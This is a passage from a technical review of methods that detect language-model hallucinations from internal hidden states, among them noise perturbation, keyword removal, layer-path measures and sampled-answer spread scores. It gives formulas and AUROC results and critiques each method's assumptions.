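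In their main case study, they tested Llama-2-7B-chat on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They drew noise uniformly from 0 to 0.07 and added it in layers 20 to 32. They used no negative noise because the activations at that point tend to be non-negative. They added the same noise to all the selected layers because each layer adds its output to a running total, where independent noise could partly cancel out.

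The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the final answers, ignoring differences in the working. One question was how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 blue bolts and half as many white ones. If three attempts gave 3, 3 and 4, the entropy would be 0.64 (using natural logarithms). The researchers counted a question as a hallucination if the most common of the ten answers was wrong.

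Liu and colleagues first turned off ordinary sampling, so that any variation came from the noise. Answers varied more on the questions the model got wrong, as the instability hypothesis predicts. When they then combined the noise with sampling at a temperature of 0.5, the AUROC of answer entropy rose from 0.716 without noise to 0.761 with it. Accuracy hardly changed, from 23.6% to 24.1%.

Both conditions used ten answers, so the gain did not come from a larger sample. It could still come partly from greater variety, which a higher temperature would also produce, and a comparison at one fixed temperature can't rule this out. Another result suggests that noise and sampling have different effects. Entropy under noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with entropy under sampling alone, so each accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other.

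Ordinary sampling misses an overconfident error that the model repeats every time, but adding noise to the hidden states might still change the answer. The correlation is compatible with some answers staying the same under sampling but changing under noise, but it doesn't show how many do or whether most of them are wrong. The model also got about three-quarters of the questions wrong, so the case study mainly covers problems beyond its ability. Errors in a model that usually succeeds may behave differently.

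The Bayesian interpretation is also less certain than the measured gain. The researchers chose the range of the noise rather than deriving it from the training data, so the perturbed models may not represent the ones that the data would support. Even if the interpretation is wrong, the method still tests whether answers resist a disturbance.

### Adding a distracting sentence

In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) also measured changes in intermediate layers, but they expected the opposite pattern, in which hidden states move more for truthful answers than for hallucinations.

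Their method builds on self-evaluation, in which a model reads a question and a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true. Luo and colleagues insert a "noise prompt" between the answer and the request for a judgement. The model writes this sentence itself, under an instruction to change the tone without contradicting the content. A small network then adjusts the vectors that represent the sentence, so that each question and answer gets its own disturbance. The method records an intermediate hidden state with and without the noise prompt, and a trained encoder converts the two states into new vectors z and z̃. The score is one minus their cosine similarity:

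Disc(z, z̃) = 1 − (z · z̃) / (‖z‖ ‖z̃‖)

The score is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. A high score counts as a sign of truth.

The argument for this direction is that a model has strong support for a correct answer, and noise can obscure that support and lower the model's confidence. Confidence in a hallucinated answer is already low or unstable, so noise has less to disrupt. Cheang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they corrupted hidden states.

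The argument is much weaker for overconfident errors, because it assumes that the model has little confidence in a hallucinated answer. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, the noise prompt can lower that confidence too. In the experiments of Cheang and colleagues, corruption changed associated errors as well as correct answers. If the noise prompt acts similarly, the method could misclassify such errors as correct.

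The training procedure makes it hard to test the expected direction. Two thresholds, τ(T) and τ(H), define the losses for truthful and hallucinated answers:

loss for a truthful answer = max(0, cos(z, z̃) − τ(T))

loss for a hallucinated answer = max(0, τ(H) − cos(z, z̃))

The first penalises truthful answers that move too little, and the second penalises hallucinations that move too much. The encoder and the noise prompts therefore learn to produce the pattern the theory predicts. Success on new questions would show that the hidden states contain information that helps separate the two groups, but not that truthful answers are naturally more sensitive.

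Luo and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 4.78% over the best earlier method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also tested the method on three other question-answering datasets. The TruthfulQA gain is relevant to confident errors because a model may have learned a popular misconception firmly. However, the researchers labelled answers as truthful or hallucinated without regard to the model's confidence.

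### Removing keywords from the question

The opposing predictions about how far a state should move suggest that distance may be the wrong thing to measure. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Wrong Key Wins* that what matters is which answer a disturbance favours.

Tong and colleagues start from errors that occur even though the model has learned the relevant facts. In one example, the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label, which fits both men, has a stronger association with Clapton in the training text, and that this association outweighs the clue that points to Stewart.

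To measure the influence of a keyword k, they replace its input vectors with the average input vector of the whole vocabulary and leave the rest of the question unchanged. They then compare the model's preference for the wrong answer over the right one before and after:

m(x) = ℓ(wrong | x) − ℓ(right | x)

u(k) = m(x) − m(x without k)

Here ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token, and u is positive when the keyword supported the wrong answer and negative when it supported the right one.

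Tong and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B on ScientistQA, a set of questions about which of two scientists fits a description. They used questions whose facts the model could recall in a separate test. Removing a keyword, such as an award or a university, shifted the margin by an average of 0.453 for wrong answers and 0.500 for correct ones. Removing unrelated text of the same length had almost no overall effect. Wrong and correct answers thus both depended heavily on particular keywords, and the strength of this dependence did not identify the errors.

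The direction of the effect was more informative. The two keywords in a pair had strong effects in opposite directions in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones. The researchers then selected 91 wrong answers for which one keyword supported the right scientist and another supported the wrong one, and had the model answer each question ten times under several conditions.

| Keyword removed | Right scientist named | Wrong scientist named |
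|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one supporting the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one supporting the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Removing random text instead of the misleading keyword left the share of right answers at 38.0%, so the improvement did not come from disturbance in general. Removing both keywords made the answers worse. A measure of only the size of the change would count improvement and deterioration as the same kind of instability.

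The first row also shows that the model was not highly certain of these wrong answers. Although its original answer to every question was wrong, it named the right scientist in more than a third of the repeated attempts. The experiment is good evidence about competition between clues, but it doesn't show that the same intervention would reverse an error that the model makes every time.

Tong and colleagues tested the suggested cause by training three small models further on invented biographies, varying how often each fictional person appeared with a particular institution. The test question mentioned an institution that fitted both candidates, so it gave no reason to choose either. The models still increasingly preferred the person who had appeared with it more often in training, so the frequency of an association can create a systematic wrong preference. In Ministral-3-3B, the measured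 preference rose from 0.013 with equal exposure to 0.564 with the most unequal exposure. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose only from 0.002 to 0.064.

### From keyword effects to a detector

The detector based on this idea can be used without knowing the correct answer. It first neutralises the question's words two at a time to find the pair that most affects the model's preference between its chosen answer and an alternative. It then deletes that pair and repeats the procedure on the remaining words.

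Tong and colleagues expect the second stage to separate two patterns: a wrong preference that reverses and a correct preference that shrinks to nearly zero. In one of their examples, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by 0.67. After they deleted "received an honorary doctorate", it preferred Hawking by 0.33. In another, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and deleting the most important clue reduced the preference to 0.01.

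A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, makes a prediction from 127 features. These include both the effects of the deletions and raw hidden states from the unperturbed question, so the main results do not measure the effects of perturbation alone. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
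| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |

For Llama, the AUROC on ScientistQA fell to 0.794 when the researchers included questions about facts the model might not know. This fits their account, since removing a misleading clue cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. The weaker results on GSM8K also make sense if arithmetic mistakes arise over several steps rather than depend on a single phrase.

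Tong and colleagues ran a kind of control that the CCPS study lacks. On ScientistQA, a classifier that used only the original margin between the two answers had AUROCs of 0.653, 0.525 and 0.586 for the three models, far below the full detector, so keyword removal does more than rescale that margin. Comparing the detector with the unperturbed hidden states is a harder test. The next table gives AUROCs for ScientistQA and, after the arrow, for questions about athletes, musicians and buildings that were not in the classifier's training data.

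| Input to the classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed hidden states | 0.894 → 0.854 | 0.807 → 0.695 | 0.762 → 0.627 |
| Changes caused by removing keywords | 0.783 → 0.859 | 0.679 → 0.832 | 0.755 → 0.831 |
| Both | 0.910 → 0.896 | 0.825 → 0.832 | 0.853 → 0.829 |

On the original kind of question, the changes added only 0.016 for Llama and 0.018 for Mistral, but 0.091 for Qwen. Most of the performance already came from the raw hidden states. But on new subjects, the changes alone did as well as the raw states for Llama and much better for the other two models. Among these perturbation methods, this is the clearest evidence that perturbing a hidden state can provide information that a plain probe misses. Targeting also mattered. When the researchers trained and tested on changes caused by removing random words, the AUROCs on new subjects were 0.784,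 0.601 and 0.633.

The detector compares two candidate answers, which gives it information an ordinary user would lack. In ScientistQA and TriviaQA, one of the two is always correct. For DROP and GSM8K, a language model writes the alternative, which may carry information about the right answer. Tong and colleagues therefore built a version that uses only the answer the model gave. Its AUROC on ScientistQA was 0.866 for Llama, 0.736 for Mistral and 0.758 for Qwen. On DROP, Qwen's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.728. Without an alternative, this version cannot determine which competing answer a deletion favours, so it ranks words by the size of their effect on the given answer.

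## Measuring change from layer to layer and token to token

Perturbation methods disturb a model and record how its answer changes. Other methods measure how the hidden states change while the model answers undisturbed. These take little extra computation, since the model has to produce those states anyway, but the results are harder to interpret because a hidden state has to change between layers for the model to work. In the prompt about Obama's birthplace, the last token's first vector represents only the word "of", so if no layer changed it, the model would have to choose the next word from "of" alone. Researchers therefore have to specify which kind of change counts as instability, such as long steps, sharp turns, a wide spread across layers or a late revision.

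### Length and direction of the path

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, treat the hidden states of successive layers as points on a path. They call the method Chain-of-Embedding, or CoE. At each layer l, they average the states z of all T tokens in the answer:

h(l) = (1/T) Σₜ z(l, t)

For each step to the next layer, they calculate the length of the step and the angle between the two vectors:

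M(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

A(l) = arccos [ h(l) · h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖) ]

They then divide each length by the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, and each angle by the angle between those two states. They average the results over all steps to get two features, Mag and Ang.

The idea came from an analogy with human thought, in which careful reasoning takes a longer route than quick intuition. In answers from Qwen2-7B, correct answers did have a higher Mag than wrong ones, and they had a lower Ang. Wang and colleagues built two scores on this pattern, and in both a high value counts as a sign of a correct answer. The first, CoE-R, is simply Mag minus Ang. The second, CoE-C, draws each step as an arrow on a flat plane, with length M(l) and direction A(l), and takes the length of the average arrow:

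CoE-C = (1/L) |Σₗ M(l) e^(iA(l))|

Here L is the number of steps, and the lengths and angles are the original ones, without the division.

We can see how the scores behave in a hypothetical model with two steps and hidden states of two numbers each. Three paths start at (1, 0) and end at (0, 1) but pass through different middle points.

| | Through (1, 1) | Through (3, 3) | Through (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
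| Step lengths | 1 and 1 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 1 and 2.2 |
| Angles | 45° and 45° | 45° and 45° | 45° and 135° |
| Mag | 0.71 | 2.55 | 1.14 |
| Ang | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CoE-R | 0.21 | 2.05 | 0.14 |
| CoE-C | 1.00 | 3.61 | 1.22 |

Both scores rank the path through (3, 3) as the most likely to be correct, because it makes a long detour without extra turning. CoE-R is lowest for the path through (1, −1), which swings away from its destination and back, but CoE-C is higher for that path than for the one through (1, 1).

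This happens because turning every arrow by the same amount does not change the length of their average. CoE-C responds to differences between the angles but not to their overall size, so it is mainly a measure of step length. Wang and colleagues tested step length alone on four models, and their results support this reading. For three of the models, its AUROC was within 0.024 of CoE-C's on every type of question.

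The main experiment tested seven models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on six datasets and used exact matching to grade the answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

| Type of question | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best of ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 (output entropy) |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 (output entropy) |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.561 (agreement between answers to altered prompts) |
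| Reading | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.593 (EigenScore) |

CoE has no classifier to train on correctness labels, which can be an advantage on unfamiliar questions. With Llama-3-8B, a method called ITI, which had learned from labelled answers to TruthfulQA, beat CoE-C on that dataset by 0.835 to 0.747. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ITI fell to 0.475 while CoE-C scored 0.712. However, Wang and colleagues did use correctness labels to find that long steps and small angles tend to accompany correct answers, and the four datasets they used for this were also part of the main experiment.

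### When the same measure points the other way

In the main experiment, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384 on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, well below chance, although step length alone reached 0.749. For this model, the angles must therefore have been strongly related to correctness in the opposite direction from the one CoE-R assumes.

Two later papers, *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), compared CoE with their own methods and found further reversals.

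| Model | Questions | CoE-R | CoE-C | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | Mathematics | 0.843 | 0.843 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.384 | 0.772 | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SciQ (science) | 0.654 | 0.751 | Srey and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ (science) | 0.323 | 0.696 | Srey and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Belebele (reading) | 0.774 | 0.698 | Ding and colleagues |
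| Llama-2-7B | Belebele (reading) | 0.601 | 0.426 | Ding and colleagues |

A score with an AUROC of 0.323 still contains information, because reversing it would give 0.677. But deciding whether to reverse it requires some labelled answers from the same model and the same kind of question. A method that needs those labels loses its main advantage over a trained probe.

Srey and colleagues object that CoE assumes too much about how hidden states should evolve. They plotted Mag and Ang for two models and found that correct and wrong answers overlapped heavily and their relative positions differed between the models. A logistic regression given the same two features could learn the direction from labels, and its AUROC was consistently higher than CoE's. They also found pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, that had identical CoE-C scores even though their paths looked quite different.

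For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, Ding and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.677 for CoE-C, but Srey and colleagues report 0.505. Most of the other methods that Srey and colleagues ran on MMLU were also close to chance, so the prompts or the grading may explain the gap better than any weakness of CoE.

### Spread across layers, one token at a time

Srey and colleagues propose a method, SIVR, that rests on the looser assumption that uncertainty shows in how widely a token's hidden states spread across the layers. It also keeps the tokens separate instead of averaging them. In one of their examples, a model writes that Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, is a city in Portugal. The spread starts high, settles and then jumps at the word "Portugal", a jump that an average over the sentence would hide.

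SIVR calculates three numbers for each token. The first is the generalised variance,

v = log det(Σ + αI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token's hidden states over all layers, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that keeps the result finite. The second is the circular variance, which ignores the length of the vectors and measures how much their directions differ:

c = 1 − ‖ (1/(L+1)) Σₗ h(l)/‖h(l)‖ ‖

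The third is the entropy of the model's output probabilities for that token.

The three small paths show why it helps to use both kinds of variance. The determinant of the covariance matrix is 0.08 for the path through (1, 1), 2.08 for the one through (3, 3) and 0.08 for the one through (1, −1), so it rises for the long detour but not for the reversal. The circular variance for the same paths is 0.20, 0.20 and 0.42, so it rises only for the reversal. Neither number depends on the order of the layers, so SIVR measures how scattered the states are and not the route between them.

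A small transformer network processes these numbers in token order and learns from labelled answers how to weigh them. It can therefore learn that a wide spread is a bad sign for one model and a good sign for another. The complete method also gives the network a compressed version of the raw hidden states. Srey and colleagues tested the parts separately with Ministral-8B and averaged the AUROCs over their question sets.

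| Input to the network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generalised and circular variance | 0.713 |
| Both variances and output entropy | 0.763 |
| Raw hidden states | 0.755 |
| Everything (complete SIVR) | 0.781 |

The spread across layers predicts errors, and combining the two variances with output entropy gives three numbers per token that predict errors as well as thousands do. But entropy accounts for a large part of that performance, and it is available without reading any hidden states. The comparison does not include a network that reads only the entropy of each token, so it can't show how much the variances add.

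The complete method averaged an AUROC of 0.795 across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest competitor, TAD, which learns from attention weights and token probabilities, averaged 0.764. Both methods need correctness labels. Srey and colleagues produced some of their labels with ROUGE, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong.

The three numbers also transferred better than raw hidden states to unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on others, the average AUROC for raw hidden states fell by 0.217, to 0.494, which is no better than chance. For the three numbers, it fell by 0.122, to 0.606. The complete method, which includes the raw states, reached 0.587. Tong and colleagues saw a similar advantage for changes over raw states when they removed keywords. In SIVR, however, the output entropy could be the part that transfers.

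### When the state settles

A measure can also focus on when the change happens. Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (2026), start from the observation that when a model is confident about a token, the token often becomes recognisable in early layers and then stays the same. They follow each token by comparing its hidden state at every layer with its state at the last layer, L:

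s(l) = cos(h(l), h(L))

They smooth this curve and find the layer τ, from the tenth onwards, at which it bends most sharply. They then calculate one score for the layers up to τ and another for the layers after it:

stability = 1 − variance of s(1), …, s(τ)

convergence = (1/(L−τ)) Σ [s(l) − s(l−1)], summed over l = τ+1, …, L

The method treats high values of both scores as signs of confidence. It adds the two scores with equal weight and combines the tokens according to the attention each receives from the last token. It does not require correctness labels.

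Bu and colleagues intend the convergence score to separate a direct approach to the final state from a slow or hesitant one. But nearly all the terms in the sum cancel out. Since s(L) is always 1, what remains is

convergence = (1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ)

The score therefore depends only on the curve's value at layer τ and on τ itself, so a smooth approach and an erratic one that reach the same point get the same score. It is highest when the state is still far from its final direction and few layers remain. In a model with 32 layers, a token with a similarity of 0.9 at layer 20 would score 0.008, and one with a similarity of 0.3 at layer 28 would score 0.175. The second token changes direction late, yet it counts as the more confident of the two under this formula. This is hard to reconcile with the observation that confident predictions settle early.

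The combined score nevertheless had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy and five other methods in every case Bu and colleagues tested. They used six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.623 to 0.837.

For Qwen-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a text, stability alone had an AUROC of 0.511 and convergence alone had 0.474, but together they reached 0.767. Across all models and datasets, each part alone ranged from about 0.41 to 0.71. Two nearly useless scores can combine into a useful one if their irrelevant variation cancels out. Until someone shows that this happens here, it is hard to say what the combined score measures, and its success is weak evidence for the account of early stability and fast convergence.

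Bu and colleagues also report correlations of only 0.01 to 0.14 between their score and semantic entropy. If the score holds separate information, it might detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy misses. Testing this would require calculating the score's AUROC on only the questions where all the samples agree.

### What drives each update

Two layers can change a hidden state by the same amount in different ways. One may copy information from earlier tokens through its attention block, while the other adds stored knowledge through its feed-forward network. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to measure which source contributes more.

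They begin with the attention that the current token pays to each token in the context, averaged over all attention heads. They then take the update that the layer makes to the current token's hidden state, Δh, and calculate how far it points towards each context token's hidden state h(j):

p(j) = Δh · h(j) / ‖h(j)‖

A softmax turns these values into a distribution that they can compare with the attention. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, P and Q, calculated over the tokens that receive the most attention:

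JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, R) + ½ KL(Q, R), where R = ½(P + Q)

The score is zero when the distributions are identical. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network did. This interpretation is only approximate, because an attention block transforms the vectors it collects before adding them to the hidden state. Its contribution can therefore point away from the original vectors even when the feed-forward network adds nothing.

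The score does not measure how large a change is or whether it is good or bad. A classifier with fewer than 16,000 parameters receives the average score at each layer and learns from labelled answers which patterns go with errors. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.844. It beat SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's plain probe, in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions were on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA led by 0.823 to 0.768 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.765 to 0.733 for Llama-3-8B.

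In an experiment with Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention scores with equal values for every token, and the AUROCs on the four datasets fell from 0.800–0.844 to 0.772–0.799. This indicates that most of the performance came from how evenly an update points towards the different context tokens, and that comparing the update with attention added less. Removing the middle third of the layers reduced performance most on three of the four datasets, which fits the earlier finding that factual recall depends on those layers.

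The classifier's scores for single tokens varied widely within an answer. When a model wrongly answered "The Vietnam War draft", the classifier gave "Vietnam" a 0.19 probability of being right but gave "The" 0.98. Common words such as "The" add noise when a method averages over the whole answer.

### A detector that measures no change

The full title of *DRIFT* refers to representational inconsistencies, and Li and colleagues describe it as a method based on inconsistency inside the model. However, its procedure does not compare layers, tokens or repeated answers. A small network g reads the raw hidden states h(l) from one intermediate layer and predicts the probability p that the answer is correct:

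p = g(h(l))

This makes it a plain probe, trained on labelled answers. Its results show what hidden states contain but are not evidence about instability. The table gives two AUROC values for it. The value before the arrow uses only the question, and the value after it also uses the answer.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.821 → 0.890 | 0.799 → 0.838 | 0.712 → 0.779 | 0.808 → 0.828 |
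| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 → 0.940 | 0.833 → 0.884 | 0.822 → 0.871 | 0.840 → 0.877 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.839 → 0.888 | 0.830 → 0.860 | 0.747 → 0.759 | 0.796 → 0.831 |

With the answer included, the probe outperformed both semantic entropy and HaloScope in ten of the twelve cases. HaloScope, which also uses hidden states, did best on MMLU-Pro for Llama and Gemma. The researchers chose the best layer for each method in each case, which probably makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. The probe's best layer varied between models. On WebQuestions, it was around layer 14 of 32 for Llama and layer 20 of 28 for Qwen.

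Much of the signal is present before the model writes anything, so that part can't come from changes that occur while the model answers. *DRIFT* also acknowledges that its probe detects cases where the model is uncertain but cannot detect systematic errors the model learned from incorrect training data, a limit that matters for overconfident errors.

### Why correct answers can involve more change

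On several of these measures, hidden states move more when the answer is correct, which is the opposite of what the simplest form of the instability hypothesis predicts. Ding and colleagues found this pattern in movement from layer to layer. To compute their drift score, they select the tokens that receive the most attention from the final token, average those tokens' hidden states at each layer, and then average the distance between neighbouring layers. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, larger drift predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.76.

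They also measured dispersion, the average distance of an answer's tokens from their common centre within a layer. Correct answers again tended to have higher dispersion, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the same test. Dispersion depends partly on the length of the answer, since a one-token answer has a dispersion of zero whether or not it is correct.

Ding and colleagues explain these results by saying that a model develops a correct answer gradually, whereas the representation of a hallucinated answer stagnates. Experiments by Cheang and colleagues suggest a more specific reason. They found that the subject's vectors were shorter in unassociated errors, which resemble guesses. If recalling a fact adds a lot to the hidden state, known answers should produce longer steps than guesses.

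The same account could explain the angles in CoE. A step of a given length turns a short vector more than a long one. Moving one unit sideways from (1, 0) turns the vector by 45°, but the same move from (3, 0) turns it by 18°. Wang and colleagues saw that the intermediate states of wrong answers lay closer to the origin and attribute the larger angles to this. They describe these angles as a sign of unstable thinking, but they may just be another effect of shorter vectors.

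If this is right, measures of path length mainly detect missing knowledge and would probably miss firmly learned mistakes (associated errors), where the subject's vectors were nearly as long as in correct answers. This prediction is uncertain because Cheang and colleagues measured the subject's tokens in the question, while CoE and the drift score average over tokens in the answer. Comparing path lengths for associated errors and correct answers would test it directly.

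### Long reasoning

It is even less obvious whether instability accompanies more errors or fewer when a model writes out many steps of reasoning before it answers. A model that corrects a mistake by switching methods may reach the right answer through a more varied sequence of hidden states than a model that follows a wrong method throughout.

Ding and colleagues included two models trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model to write long reasoning. They averaged normalised drift and dispersion into one score, which requires no labels, and took more change as a sign of a correct answer. The table compares this score's AUROC with that of output entropy.

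| Model | Questions | Combined score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 0.742 | 0.646 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | TheoremQA | 0.764 | 0.502 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | GSM8K | 0.653 | 0.652 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | TheoremQA | 0.668 | 0.549 |

More change was again associated with correct answers, and on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, the score was far more informative than entropy. But the score is averaged over the whole response, so it can't distinguish a useful correction from aimless changes. Low dispersion could also occur when a model gets stuck and repeats itself, but a reader could see that repetition in the text.

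*DRIFT* tested its probe on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-7B reasons in several steps, giving it the question and only the first part of the response. Going from the first 5% of the response to all of it raised the AUROC by only 0.049. Most of the information the probe could use was therefore available early in the reasoning, so little of its performance can come from errors that become visible only as the reasoning goes wrong.

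SIVR keeps the order of the tokens, so it could in principle pick up such a moment. On MATH, a set of competition problems with long solutions, it scored 0.835 to SAPLMA's 0.781 for Llama-3.2-3B. For Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored slightly higher, 0.799 to 0.791, although it reads only the last token's hidden state.

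## Measuring spread across sampled answers and distance from familiar states

Measures of spread compare several answers to the same question, whereas measures of change across layers are computed from one answer at a time. Comparing only the wording can mislead, since "Britain" and "England" are different words but may be the same answer. Several research groups therefore compare the model's hidden states for each answer.

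### EigenScore

The model answers the same question several times, with random sampling so that the answers can differ. The researchers record a hidden state from each answer, usually at its last token in the middle layer, and calculate how widely these vectors spread.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, did this with ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They put the K hidden states side by side in a matrix Z and calculated

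Σ = ZᵀJZ

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ

Here J subtracts each vector's mean from its entries, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction. The constant α = 0.001 keeps the logarithms finite. When the answers agree, the vectors all point the same way, so every eigenvalue except one falls to 0.001 and the score is very low. A high score counts as a sign of error.

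The prompt and the tokens of an answer determine its hidden states, so two answers with the same wording have the same vector. The number of eigenvalues above 0.001 therefore can't exceed the number of different wordings. In one example, LLaMA-7B was asked to name the country from which the United States won its independence, and its ten answers were a mixture of "britain", "england" and "great britain". Three eigenvalues were above 0.001 (4.47, 0.28 and 0.04), and the score was −2.23, using logarithms to base 10. This was below the threshold of −1.74, so EigenScore correctly accepted the answer, while a measure of shared words rejected it.

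On LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.804 on CoQA and 0.815 on SQuAD, two reading-comprehension datasets, compared with 0.748 and 0.749 for similarity in wording. Its lead was smaller on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, the average token log-probability of a single answer did slightly better than EigenScore (0.836 to 0.827). *MMD-Flagger* (2025) reports much weaker results for EigenScore on the MUCH dataset, with AUROCs of 0.549, 0.398 and 0.579.

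### Effective rank

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, wanted a score with a clearer meaning. They also put the hidden states in a matrix, but they use its singular values σᵢ, which show how strongly the vectors point in each direction. They turn these into shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

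effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.325 and an effective rank of about 1.38, while shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.693 and an effective rank of 2. Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of different meanings among the answers.

The shares correspond to angles. The table shows both scores for two answers whose hidden states have length 1 and entries that average zero.

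| Angle between the two states | Shares | Effective rank | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 and 0 | 1 | −1.35 |
| 12.7° | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 | −0.65 |
| 90° | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.00 |

Both scores rise as the vectors move apart, so their similar performance is unsurprising. Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on four datasets, sampling ten answers to each question. Effective rank had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 12 model-dataset pairs, but its average lead over the best competing method was only 0.002 to 0.003 for each model. They labelled the answers with ROUGE, whose errors could easily outweigh a difference of that size.

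They also tried using a single answer, calculating the effective rank of three neighbouring layers at a time. The rank was around 1.9 for nearly every answer, right or wrong, and its AUROC was about 0.57. They suggest that the ordinary randomness of text generation hides the model's lack of knowledge in any single answer, and that repeated answers reveal it.

### The cost of turning one answer into another

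EigenScore and effective rank reduce each answer to one vector, which may lose information if only a few words in a long answer are doubtful. Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, keep the hidden states of all the tokens. They treat each answer as a cloud of points and measure how much work it takes to move one cloud onto another. The distance between answers i and j is

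D(i, j) = √( min Σₜₛ P(t, s) ‖z(i, t) − z(j, s)‖² )

where P(t, s) is the share of the cloud moved from token t of one answer to token s of the other. Every token in an answer has the same weight, and the minimum is over all ways of moving the whole cloud.

Suppose hidden states are single numbers. One answer has tokens at 0 and 4, and another has both tokens at 2. Both answers average 2, so averaging the tokens would show no difference. The transport distance between them is 2, however, because each token has to move by 2.

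Ding and colleagues calculate this distance for every pair of ten answers and derive two scores. AvgWD is the average distance. EigenWD converts the distances into similarities,

S(i, j) = exp(−D(i, j)² / 2b²)

and measures how evenly the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are spread. The scale b is the median of the positive distances for that question. Doubling every distance therefore leaves EigenWD essentially unchanged, so it responds to how the answers cluster and not to how far apart they are. Ten trivial rewordings could score as high as ten contradictory answers.

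The researchers tested five models on reading comprehension, mathematics and summarisation. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four datasets. The measures in the last two columns can be computed from the text of the answers alone. Discrete semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning, and lexical similarity measures how much their wording overlaps.

| Model | AvgWD | EigenWD | Effective rank | EigenScore | Discrete semantic entropy | Lexical similarity |
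|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.715 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.685 | 0.689 |

The better transport score beat the better text-based score by 0.010 to 0.033. EigenWD did best on the Llama models and AvgWD on the Qwen models, so a user would need labelled answers to choose between them. EigenScore and effective rank scored nearly the same on four of the five models and had no consistent advantage over comparing the texts.

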